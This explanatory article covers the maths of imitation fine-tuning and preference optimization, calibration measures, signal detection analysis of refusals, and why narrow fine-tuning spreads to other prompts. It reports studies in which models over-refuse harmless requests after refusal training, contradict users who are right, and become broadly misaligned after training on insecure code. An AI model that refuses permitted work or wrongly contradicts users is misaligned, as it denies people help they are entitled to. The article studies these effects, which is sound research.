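# Why imitation fine-tuning can undo behaviours that preference optimization repairs

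## What are imitation fine-tuning, preference optimization and a calibrated judgment?

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and preference optimization are two ways to adjust a language model after its main training. In SFT, also called imitation fine-tuning, developers supply example answers and raise the probability that the model will produce them. In preference optimization, they supply pairs of answers to the same prompt, one better and one worse, and train the model to favour the better one. The most common version is direct preference optimization (DPO).

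Both methods have side effects. A small set of example refusals may teach a model to refuse many harmless requests as well as dangerous ones. Examples of admitting ignorance can make a model abstain from questions it would have answered correctly. A later preference stage sometimes repairs this damage. Researchers disagree about how much of the repair comes from the preference loss and how much from the source of the answers or the learning rate. Their disagreement is hard to follow without knowing what each method computes. It also depends on the meaning of "calibrated", a word with two easily confused senses.

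### How a model assigns probability to an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and whatever text already follows it, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the next one. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these, as Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) set out in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, a survey of the field:

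$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x)\times\pi_\theta(y_2\mid x,\,y_1)\times\cdots\times\pi_\theta(y_T\mid x,\,y_{<T}).$$

Here x is the prompt, y is an answer of T tokens, y_t is its t-th token, and y_{<t} is the tokens before that one. The model's parameters, the numbers that training changes, are written θ, and π_θ is the model, treated as a probability distribution over answers. If an answer has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the answer's probability is their product, 0.36. Long answers have very small probabilities, so researchers work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. The probabilities of all possible answers add up to one, so raising the probability of one answer lowers the probability of others, including some the trainer never considered.

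Training usually runs in three stages: pretraining, SFT on demonstrations of good answers, and a preference stage. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text and picks up most of its knowledge. In the older form of the preference stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers sample pairs of answers from the SFT model, ask people which is better, fit a separate reward model to the choices, and then train the language model to score well on it. DPO skips the reward model. The order of the stages is a convention, and developers depart from it. Zhao and colleagues describe pipelines that mix SFT, preference training, reinforcement learning and distillation in several rounds. Another departure is to take a chat model that has already been through its preference stage and fine-tune it on a small set of new examples, which is the usual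 setting in which imitation undoes learned behaviours.

### The SFT loss

A loss is a number that training tries to make small. For SFT it is the cross-entropy, averaged over a dataset D of prompts and example answers:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})\right].$$

The symbol 𝔼 means an average over the dataset. A token to which the model gives probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and a token at 0.01 adds 4.6, so low-probability tokens dominate the loss. The model predicts each token from the example's earlier tokens, rather than from tokens it generated itself.

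What is this loss aiming at? The answer needs one more quantity, the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence, which measures how far a distribution Q lies from a distribution P:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_{y}P(y)\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}.$$

The KL divergence from P to Q is zero when the two are identical and grows as Q gives less probability to things that are common under P. It isn't symmetric. If P splits two answers 90 to 10 and Q splits them evenly, the divergence from P to Q is 0.37 and from Q to P it is 0.51. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) point out in *Know When You're Wrong* that minimizing the SFT loss is the same as minimizing the KL divergence between the data and the model. SFT therefore trains the model to match the distribution of the examples, whatever it is. If every example in a dataset is a refusal, the loss is lowest for a model that refuses every prompt of that kind. The loss accounts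 for prompts where refusing would be a mistake only if someone adds them to the data.

### The DPO loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the aim of the older method, which is to earn a high reward r without drifting far from a reference model:

$$\max_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\right).$$

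The reference model π_ref is a frozen copy of the model as it stood before this stage, normally the SFT model. The number β sets the price of drifting. This problem has an exact solution, and turning the solution around expresses the reward through the model that maximizes it:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

The awkward part is Z(x), a sum over every possible answer, which nobody can compute in practice. But Rafailov and colleagues also assume a standard model of human choice, the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. Both answers in a pair share the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels in the subtraction. What remains is a loss that needs only the two models and the pairs. It is easiest to read with a short name, Δ, for the log-ratio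 of the two models on an answer, which is the amount by which training has moved that answer's log-probability:

$$\Delta_\theta(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x).$$

The DPO loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\left[\log\sigma\bigl(\beta\,\Delta_\theta(y_w)-\beta\,\Delta_\theta(y_l)\bigr)\right].$$

In this formula, D is a dataset of preference pairs, y_w is the chosen answer and y_l is the rejected one. The logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^{−z}) turns any real number into a number between 0 and 1.

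When training starts, the model equals its reference, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is −ln σ(0) = −ln 0.5 ≈ 0.69. Suppose training then raises the log-probability of the chosen answer by 2 and lowers that of the rejected answer by 3, a gap of 5. With β at 0.1, the input to σ is 0.5 and the loss falls to 0.47. With β at 0.5, the same gap lowers the loss to 0.08. Widening it further would then lower the loss only slightly, so a large β keeps the model near its reference.

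The DPO loss contains no separate KL term, so the restraint acts through the answers in the dataset, and the loss doesn't measure drift on other prompts. The loss also depends only on the gap between the chosen and rejected answers. Xie and colleagues stress that DPO scores relative probabilities while SFT scores absolute ones, so a model can do well on the DPO loss with the chosen answer at almost any absolute probability.

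### Where the answers come from

The formulas don't specify who wrote the answers. Data is on-policy when the answers come from the model being trained, in its current state, and off-policy when they come from people, other models, or earlier versions of the same model. On-policy data contains the model's own habits and mistakes, so training can correct them. Off-policy data can include answers the model would rarely write on its own. Zhao and colleagues distinguish this from offline versus online training, which depends on whether the dataset stays fixed or grows during training.

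Both SFT and DPO can train on a model's own output or on text from elsewhere, so the choice between them does not determine whether the data is on-policy. The original recipe for DPO samples its pairs from the SFT model, so they begin close to on-policy, but the set is fixed and the model moves away from it as it learns. Zhao and colleagues class this ordinary offline form as off-policy. Developers also reuse public preference datasets that quite different models wrote. When the model behind the pairs is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first fitting the reference model to the chosen answers, which amounts to a round of SFT. SFT can also use a model's own output. Xie and colleagues had a model write solutions, kept the correct ones and fine-tuned the model on those. An experiment that compares SFT on human answers with DPO on the model's own samples therefore changes both the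 training method and the source of the data.

### Calibration as confidence that matches accuracy

In the usual technical sense, a model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of the answers it gives with confidence 0.7, seven in ten should be correct. Calibration is a property of a set of answers and is separate from accuracy. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, distinguish three measures of confidence: the probability the model assigns to its answer, a figure it states in words ("I am 80% sure"), and behaviour such as hedging or declining to answer. These can disagree within one model, so a claim about calibration is hard to interpret without knowing which one the researchers measured. For long free-form answers, where the probability of the exact wording is not very useful, Xie and colleagues ask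 the model whether its answer is correct. They then measure confidence by dividing the probability of "Yes" by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No".

Three measures recur. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts N answers into M bins by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin B_m, weighted by the bin's size:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

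The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the confidence p̂_i in answer i and the outcome y_i, which is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong:

$$\mathrm{BS}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\hat p_i-y_i)^2.$$

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly picked correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly picked wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than random guessing. Lower is better for ECE and the Brier score.

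Suppose a model answers ten questions. It gives five answers with confidence 0.9, of which four are right, and five with confidence 0.6, of which two are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.1 and 0.2, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is their average, 0.15. Changing only the confidence figures can change the ECE, even though the ten answers stay the same.

| Confidence in the two groups | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
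|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6 | 60% | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.71 |
| 0.6 for every answer | 60% | 0 | 0.240 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 and 0.4 | 60% | 0 | 0.200 | 0.71 |

The middle row has a perfect ECE but can't distinguish good answers from bad, because it gives them all the same confidence. The Brier score penalizes this. AUROC measures only ranking and ignores calibration, so the overconfident first row and the well-calibrated third get the same score. ECE also depends on how the bins are drawn, because the errors of an overconfident group and an underconfident group in the same bin cancel out.

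Overconfidence like that in the first row is often easy to fix. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, a 2017 paper on classifiers that predate chat models, found that calibration got worse even as classification errors fell, and that temperature scaling was usually enough to repair it. Temperature scaling divides the network's raw scores by a single constant before converting them to probabilities, and no choice of constant will fix the problem in the middle row.

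### Calibration as knowing when a behaviour is called for

People also call a model's judgment well calibrated when it refuses the requests it should refuse and helps with the rest. ECE doesn't measure this, so a model could have a low ECE on trivia questions and still refuse to explain how to kill a Python process.

The standard tool here is signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint stimuli. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, list applications from memory tests to jury verdicts, and the structure is always the same. Each case produces some amount of evidence, and the observer responds "yes" if the evidence exceeds a threshold. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) apply this to refusal in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*. Refusing an unsafe request is a hit,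 refusing a safe one is a false alarm, and two numbers follow from the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F:

$$d'=z(H)-z(F),\qquad c=-\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H)+z(F)],$$

where z converts a proportion into the matching point on a standard normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.9) is 1.28. The first number, d′, is discrimination: how far apart the harmful and harmless requests lie on the evidence scale, in standard deviations. The second, c, is the position of the threshold, and a lower c means more refusing of everything. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses the term "threshold shift" for a movement in c.

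In an invented example, a model refuses 90% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones. Its developers then fine-tune it on a set of refusals, and the run ends in one of two ways, A or B.

| | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | d′ | c | Harmful refused once the threshold moves to bring harmless refusals to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90% | 10% | 2.56 | 0 | 90% |
| Outcome A | 99% | 39% | 2.61 | −1.02 | 91% |
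| Outcome B | 99% | 80% | 1.48 | −1.58 | 58% |

On a test made up only of harmful requests, A and B look equally successful. *Signal Detection Theory*, an encyclopedia article (Wixted, 2026), describes the same problem in a memory test that shows people only faces they have seen before. Someone with total amnesia who answers "yes" every time scores 100%. To tell A and B apart, the test must also include harmless requests.

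Once harmless requests are included, A and B both look bad, but in different ways. In A, the model distinguishes harmful from harmless requests as well as before, but it refuses both more readily. This is a threshold shift, and moving the threshold back restores the original behaviour. In B, the evidence for harmful and harmless requests overlaps much more than before, so the model has lost discrimination. Its threshold has moved too, but moving it back doesn't help enough, because at 10% false alarms the model would now catch only 58% of harmful requests. B needs training that teaches the model to tell the two kinds of request apart again.

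Factory quality inspectors, for example, find fewer faulty items as a shift wears on. Stanislaw and Todorov note that the cause is usually a drift in the inspectors' threshold for calling an item faulty. Remedies for a drifting threshold would fail if the inspectors' sensitivity, their ability to tell faulty items from good ones, had declined.

There is direct evidence that c can change in language models while d′ stays nearly constant. Gupta and Tanwisuth tested 13 models with eight kinds of system prompt, the standing instructions placed before a conversation. Prompts that stressed refusing gave a mean c of 0.30, against 0.55 for prompts that stressed answering, and the difference had the same sign in every model. Making the instructions more explicit lowered c further but barely changed d′, which stayed between 2.35 and 2.41. Rewording the prompt is therefore a plausible repair for outcome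 A but a poor one for outcome B.

Changing a model's weights can move its threshold for answering "yes" or improve its discrimination between cases. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) built 1,880 questions about whether using a tool is wise in a given situation, such as running a humidifier in a very dry room or a dangerously wet one. They trained four models to imitate copies of themselves whose internal activations they had nudged towards "yes". This moved the threshold without significantly changing discrimination, and accuracy rose by one to five points. Training the same models on the correct answers improved discrimination, brought the threshold close to neutral, and raised accuracy by 17 to 24 points. This was also supervised training, on data that included both wise and unwise uses, so it is hard to argue that imitation itself destroys discrimination. But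 the gain didn't carry over to other benchmarks, so relearning a distinction in one domain may not restore it elsewhere.

Threshold shifts also occur between releases of commercial models. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark of when AI agents should decline to act, reports that d′ barely changed between two generations of DeepSeek's models (1.27 to 1.32) while c rose from 0.49 to 0.76. In this benchmark a higher c means less abstaining, so the newer model was more likely to act but barely better at distinguishing when it should. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 both measures rose, d′ from 1.37 to 1.78 and c from 0.13 to 0.47. Changes in both measures at once are probably common.

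The formula for d′ assumes that the evidence for both kinds of request follows normal curves of equal width, and a single pair of rates can't test that assumption. If it fails, a pure threshold shift will change d′ as well. d′ is also sensitive to small changes in extreme rates. If the model in outcome A had refused 98% of harmful requests instead of 99%, a difference of one answer in a test of 100 harmful prompts, its d′ would have been 2.33 instead of 2.61. A difference of 0.05, like that between the first two rows of the table, is therefore negligible, but the fall to 1.48 in outcome B is too large for one answer to explain.

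d′ also doesn't show what is happening inside the model. Gupta and Tanwisuth point out that it describes how closely refusals match harmful requests, not whether the model can recognize harm. A model in outcome B might still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones internally but no longer act on the difference, in which case a repair could be quicker than d′ would lead us to expect.

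## Why does training on a few examples change behaviour far beyond them?

A model uses the same weights to answer every prompt, so fine-tuning on one example also changes its answers to prompts outside the training examples. The model needs this spread to learn anything general, but the same process also leads it to apply learned behaviours where they don't belong. A change spreads further when the example causes a larger weight update and when the model processes other prompts similarly to that example, unless further examples counteract it.

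### What a single example does to the scores

Before a language model produces probabilities, it computes a raw score z_v for every token v in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_v=\frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

Differentiating the SFT loss with respect to these scores gives a very simple result. Training pushes each score by

$$-\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}}{\partial z_v}=\mathbf{1}[v=y]-p_v,$$

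where 𝟏[v = y] is 1 for the token in the example and 0 for every other token. The push is the target minus the current probability. Suppose a model is about to answer a user's claim and gives 0.7 to "Yes", 0.2 to "No" and 0.1 to "Perhaps", while the example answer starts with "No". The pushes are then −0.7, +0.8 and −0.1. Once "No" has reached 0.95, the push on it is only +0.05, but it never falls to zero, because finite scores can't produce a probability of exactly 1.

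If 80% of the example answers to a prompt start with "No" and the rest with "Yes", the loss is lowest when the model gives "No" a probability of 0.8. But most fine-tuning datasets have only one answer per prompt, so training on them moves the model towards certainty even where the writer of the answer was guessing.

### How the change reaches other prompts

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, split the effect of one training step on another answer into three factors. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, a doctoral thesis, gives the derivation in full. Call the training prompt x_u, its example answer y_u, and some other prompt x_o. A step of gradient descent moves the weights in the direction that raises the score of y_u on x_u. The new weights also give new scores on x_o, and softmax converts these into new probabilities. By the chain rule,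 the change is

$$\Delta\log\pi(\cdot\mid x_o)\approx-\eta\,\mathcal{A}(x_o)\,\mathcal{K}(x_o,x_u)\,\mathcal{G}(x_u,y_u).$$

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. 𝒢 is the gap between the current probabilities and the target, which with the minus sign becomes the push described above. 𝒦 measures how far the two prompts depend on the same weights:

$$\mathcal{K}(x_o,x_u)=\nabla_\theta z(x_o)\,\nabla_\theta z(x_u)^{\top}.$$

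Each ∇_θ z lists how the scores on a prompt respond to a small change in each weight. 𝒦 is large when the scores on both prompts respond to the same weights in the same way, so the push on x_u carries over to x_o, and it is close to zero when they depend on different weights. The last factor, 𝒜, subtracts a weighted average from the change, so the probabilities on x_o still add up to one.

Ren illustrates this with handwritten digits. After a training step on a picture of a 4, the classifier gives the label "4" a higher probability for a picture of a 9, which looks similar. Its prediction for a picture of a 0 hardly changes.

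In a language model, the effect is a sum over tokens, and the similarity depends on the answer as well as the prompt. Ren fine-tuned models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 prompts with human-preferred answers, and tracked the probability of several kinds of alternative answer for 500 of those prompts. Rephrasings of the trained answer became more likely at first because they were similar to it. This effect weakened as the gap between the model's predictions and the trained answer closed, while the growing probability of the exact wording reduced the probability of everything else, so the rephrasings then became less likely. Scrambled, ungrammatical answers had almost no similarity to the trained answer and became less likely throughout.

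By contrast, answers that belonged to other training questions kept becoming more probable on the wrong question throughout training, because training on their own examples also raised their probability. Ren hypothesizes that this explains one kind of hallucination, in which a model answers question A with a phrase it learned for question B. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) provides independent support, citing a finding that newly learned answers become more probable even in irrelevant contexts.

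The decomposition is a first-order approximation that holds for one small training step. Adding up its effects over a whole run works only if the similarities between prompts stay in roughly the same order throughout. Ren checked this directly on digits but not on large chat models.

### Two hundred corrections

In each of 200 invented training conversations, the user says something false and the model corrects it. The rules "correct the user when the user is wrong" and "always correct the user" both fit these data perfectly. A model that corrects the user with probability 0.99 in every conversation has a loss of about 0.01 on that decision, whichever rule it follows.

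Which rule it ends up closer to depends on the similarity factor. Suppose the model starts out correcting 88% of mistaken users and 12% of users who are right. In log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), these are +2 and −2. Let k be the similarity between the two kinds of prompt, as a fraction of a prompt's similarity to itself. Each rise of 1 in the log-odds of correcting a mistaken user then brings a rise of k in the log-odds of correcting a user who is right. Training until the model corrects 99.8% of mistaken users has these effects:

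| Similarity k | Corrects mistaken users | Corrects users who are right |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 88% | 12% |
| 0.1 | 99.8% | 17% |
| 0.5 | 99.8% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 99.8% | 77% |

k is plausibly high here, because "The Danube flows into the Black Sea, doesn't it?" and the same question about the North Sea differ by one word, and the model has to use a stored fact to tell them apart. Small datasets add to the problem. Each of the 200 examples has its own topic, but they all share a tone and perhaps an opening phrase, so the training updates for these shared features add up, while those for individual topics point in different directions.

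In this simple model, the damage is a threshold shift, meaning that the model corrects everyone more readily after training. It also separates the two kinds of user better, because the gap between the two log-odds grows from 4 before training to 6 at k = 0.5.

Now add 200 conversations in which the user is right and the model agrees. The formula for the loss stays the same, but the two rules no longer tie. "Always correct" has a loss of 4.6 on each new example and 2.3 on average, while the discriminating rule stays at 0.01. The new examples also push back directly. With constant factors absorbed into η, one step on each kind of example changes the log-odds ℓ of correcting by

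$$\Delta\ell_{\mathrm{wrong}}=\eta\,[(1-p_{\mathrm{wrong}})-k\,p_{\mathrm{right}}],\qquad \Delta\ell_{\mathrm{right}}=\eta\,[k\,(1-p_{\mathrm{wrong}})-p_{\mathrm{right}}],$$

where p_wrong and p_right are the probabilities of correcting each kind of user. At the starting values these come to +0.12η(1 − k) and −0.12η(1 − k). The threshold stays where it was and the gap widens, but the factor 1 − k means that progress is slow when the prompts are very similar. At k = 1 the two sets of examples cancel and the model learns nothing from them.

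Commercial models make mistakes much like the one in this example. Asked "Is 5+8=13?", Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 answered "No, 5+8=13 is incorrect. The correct answer is 5+8=13." In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) attribute such mistakes to the way developers assemble training data from separate chunks, each meant to teach one behaviour. A chunk contains examples of the behaviour but rarely shows when the model shouldn't use it. Their automated search for unwarranted contradictions succeeded in 52% of its final outputs for Haiku 4.5, 9% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 85% for Tülu 3, a model with public training data. Because the search was designed to find failures, these figures are weak evidence of how often ordinary users meet them. The failures mostly persisted when the prompts were rephrased. In Tülu 3, Murray and colleagues traced many of them to patterns in the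 SFT data that had persisted through the later preference and reinforcement learning stages, so later training doesn't necessarily repair what a model learned in SFT.

Over-refusal is a better test of the similarity explanation because Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured the similarity itself in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*. They fine-tuned three base models on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals. The models then refused more than 20% of harmless prompts that sound harmful, such as the question about killing a Python process. Early in training, one model gave refusals a probability of about 10% even on ordinary prompts. The similarity between harmful prompts and harmless ones that sound harmful was high from the start, and SFT barely changed it.

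Lu and colleagues then tried two remedies. The obvious one was to add harmful-sounding prompts with helpful answers. The other was to first train the model's internal representations of the two kinds of prompt to differ, then train the model on the original refusal data. The table shows the share of harmless prompts that each model answered, averaged over the four benchmarks that did not overlap with the training prompts.

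| Model | Refusals and ordinary instructions | With answered lookalikes added | With the separation stage first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 77.5% | 77.5% | 88.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.0% | 77.5% | 88.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 81.8% | 81.8% | 91.5% |

Safety on harmful prompts stayed within two points of its original level in the larger models and rose in the smallest. These results fit the factor 1 − k quite well, since adding the opposite cases did little while the prompts remained similar, and making the prompts less similar helped a lot. But the added lookalikes came from a pool of only 250, compared with 1,000 refusals, so a larger and more varied set might have done better. In a tool-use experiment by Dong and colleagues, SFT on both wise and unwise uses made the model better at telling the two apart, which suggests that two-sided data can work well.

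### Answers the model did not know

Well before these studies, researchers suspected that SFT teaches models to make things up. A person who writes an example answer may use facts that the model hasn't learned. Training the model to imitate such answers may teach it to answer even when it lacks the relevant facts.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, using Google's PaLM 2-S and short factual questions built from Wikidata. They asked the model each question with ten different sets of worked examples, sampling several answers per set, and counted a fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly. They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of a fixed size with varying shares of unknown facts and tested it on other questions.

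The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. If training stopped when accuracy on a separate development set peaked, after five to ten passes, the model had learned few of the unknown facts and they did almost no harm. After 50 passes it had learned them all, and it had become worse at questions it could answer before. Trained only on unknown facts, it went from 95.6% to 55.8% between those two points on the facts it had originally known best. A straight line described the relation well:

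$$\text{accuracy}=36.9+7.3\,\frac{N_{\mathrm{known}}}{|D|}-8.3\,\frac{N_{\mathrm{unknown}}}{|D|},$$

where the two N's count the known and unknown examples that the model has learned and |D| is the size of the dataset. The fit explained 86% of the variance. The same pattern held on types of question that were absent from the training data, with a smaller coefficient of −3.0. So learning where one place is located could make the model worse at naming who founded something else. Gekhman and colleagues took this as evidence that the model was learning a general habit of ungrounded answering.

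They also replaced the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know". When half the dataset was unknown, this removed the fall in accuracy between early stopping and 50 passes. Accuracy on the questions the model answered was 61.8% at both points. But at the early stop it answered only 58.7% of the questions, so it got 36% of all questions right, compared with 43% for the model trained on real answers. The change had also made the model decline some questions it could have answered correctly.

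Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) argue in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* that a model's default response to questions it can't answer comes from the unfamiliar examples in its fine-tuning data. The model can't easily connect these questions to their answers, but it can still lower its loss by learning which answers tend to go with unfamiliar questions in general. For SFT, the best guess that ignores what the particular question asks is the mix of answers among the unfamiliar examples, because at that mix the gradients from those examples cancel.

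Their tests on Llama 2 7B changed only how the training data treated unfamiliar examples. In one multiple-choice dataset, the right answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In another, they were half B and half C. As the test questions became less familiar, the first model's guesses approached an even spread and the second model's shifted towards B and C. On trivia questions, a model trained with unfamiliar examples labelled "I don't know" abstained more as questions became harder for it. When the same number of "I don't know" labels was spread over the data without regard to familiarity, the model abstained at the same rate however hard the questions were. The number of examples of a behaviour therefore doesn't determine whether a model learns when to use it.

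Reinforcement learning followed the same rule, so the dependence on unfamiliar examples is not limited to imitation. Kang and colleagues gave a reward of +2 for a correct choice and −3 for a wrong one, so a blind guess among four options earned −1.75 on average. On unfamiliar questions, the model guessed when abstaining also earned −3 and abstained when abstaining earned 0. In both cases, it chose the option with the higher average reward.

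Later work has confirmed the effect found by Gekhman and colleagues but changed the explanation. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) reproduced the effect in open-ended instruction data. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated the original design on Qwen and Llama models. Accuracy on known facts outside the training set peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the new facts. Accuracy didn't fall when the training data contained only known facts.

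Kaplan and colleagues taught models invented facts about entities with realistic names, such as the fictional city Bergadena, and about entities with random codes for names. Forgetting grew steeply with the number of realistic names, but the random codes caused almost none, even with a million new facts. If forgetting came from a general habit of answering without knowledge, as Gekhman and colleagues proposed, both kinds of entity should have caused equal amounts of it. On this evidence, overlap between the new facts and those already in the model matters most. That explanation is much closer to Ren and Sutherland's similarity factor than to the proposed habit.

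This need not contradict Kang and colleagues. They studied how a model responds to questions it has never been able to answer, while Kaplan and colleagues studied questions it used to answer correctly. A model could learn a bad default response to unfamiliar questions and separately lose some of its knowledge to interference. The loss is also smaller outside the laboratory setting. When Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned on 15,000 general instructions, accuracy on known facts fell 7.4 points from its peak but ended only 2.6 points below the original model's.

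### Narrow data and broad changes of character

Fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour even on prompts with no obvious resemblance to the training data. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that training models to write insecure code made them broadly misaligned on prompts unrelated to coding. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) describes this result and another from the same group, in which fine-tuning a model on outdated names for birds made it behave more generally as if it lived in the 19th century.

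The influence decomposition measures similarity by shared weights, so training on a coding request can affect how a model responds to a request for personal advice, even though the two look unrelated. Insecure code and bad advice may both depend on weights that govern what sort of character the model presents. Similarly, outdated bird names are typical of old books, so a shift towards an old-fashioned writer would lower the loss on all the examples at once. This explanation is plausible, but the decomposition alone can't establish it. Someone would have to measure the similarity between those particular prompts.

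Other work suggests that the spread depends on how the model was trained earlier. *Behavioral Couplings* reports that training on documents can tie two behaviours together without changing either, so that later fine-tuning on one brings out the other. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) trained tiny models to copy either the first or the last item of a sequence, and then to refuse one of the two tasks. Early in the refusal training, models that had learned both tasks at the same time also refused the other task, and did so more than models that had learned the tasks one after the other. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) finds that how far a trained persona spreads also depends on which layers are fine-tuned.

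### Conditions that make the spread worse

A dataset is one-sided, for this purpose, if it lacks opposite cases that closely resemble the ones it teaches, even if it contains many other examples. In the refusal experiment by Lu and colleagues, ordinary instructions outnumbered refusals by twenty to one, and the models still over-refused. An example of summarizing an article shares few relevant weights with a question about killing a process, so training on it does little to prevent the model from refusing that question. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that broad shifts in character can also arise when the narrow data are a small fraction of the training material.

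Repetition does the most harm when the answers are unfamiliar. When Gekhman and colleagues trained only on facts the model knew well, extending training from early stopping to 50 passes lowered accuracy from 40.5% to 40.0%. With unknown facts, it fell from 37.5% to 25.8%. The gap factor explains the difference, since a familiar answer soon has a high probability and then changes the model little, while an unfamiliar one keeps changing it for many passes.

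One-sided data can do damage over many passes even when every answer is familiar. In the invented corrections example, if each step raises the log-odds by exactly the size of the push, going from 2 to 4 takes about 50 steps, and going from 4 to 6 takes about 350 more. At k = 0.5, those 350 steps raise the share of users who are wrongly corrected from 27% to 50%. Over the same steps, the training loss falls from 0.018 to 0.002, which looks negligible on a chart.

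Researchers disagree about how far early stopping helps. Kalajdzievski (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, trained Llama 2 7B chat for 260 steps without repeating an example. Drift from the original model's predictions on Wikipedia text grew with the number of steps and rose almost linearly with improvement on the new task, so stopping early would reduce drift only by giving up some of that improvement. Gekhman and colleagues measured correct answers rather than drift, and drift can be large even when accuracy barely changes. In one of Kalajdzievski's runs, accuracy on a multiple-choice reasoning test fell only from 54.1% to 52.0%, but the fine-tuned model chose the same answer as the original on 67.2% of the questions.

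## How does a preference loss correct what imitation got wrong?

SFT lowers the probability of a wrong answer only indirectly, by raising the probability of something else. A preference pair includes the wrong answer, such as a needless refusal, and DPO lowers its probability directly. This makes preference training well suited to repairing a model that over-applies what it has imitated. How well the repair works depends on which other probabilities change at the same time, and the gradient of the loss partly shows this.

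### The gradient, term by term

For one preference pair, call the difference between the two log-ratios the margin, m:

$$m=\Delta_\theta(y_w)-\Delta_\theta(y_l).$$

The loss on the pair is −log σ(βm). The derivative of log σ(z) is σ(−z), and the reference model's log-probabilities have no gradient because the model is frozen. A step of gradient descent therefore moves the weights in the direction

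$$-\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)\,\bigl[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\bigr].$$

The gradient of log π(y_w) is the ordinary SFT update on the chosen answer, which raises its probability. The gradient of log π(y_l) has a minus sign, so it works like SFT in reverse and lowers the probability of the rejected answer. The factor σ(−βm) weights the pair by how badly the model still ranks it, compared with the reference model:

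| Margin m | Weight at β = 0.1 | Weight at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| −20 | 0.88 | over 0.999 |
| 0 (start of training) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.08 |
| 20 | 0.12 | under 0.001 |

Rafailov and colleagues used a β of 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarization. They also tried maximizing the log-probability of the chosen answer and minimizing that of the rejected one, without the weight. On summarization, this produced a few sensible words followed by "when" repeated many times. Without the weight, cutting the rejected answer's probability from one in a million to one in a billion reduces the loss as much as cutting it from one in ten to one in ten thousand, so training keeps pushing that probability down however low it already is.

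DPO's weight on a pair depends on how far the model's preference between the two answers has moved from the reference model's, so every pair starts at 0.5, whether the model ranks it well or badly. Suppose SFT has left a model preferring a needless refusal to a helpful answer by 20 in log-probability. At β = 0.1, the weight has already fallen to 0.12 by the time the two answers are equally likely. DPO's weight on a pair can therefore shrink to a fraction of its starting value before the model's preference has reversed.

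### Features that both answers share

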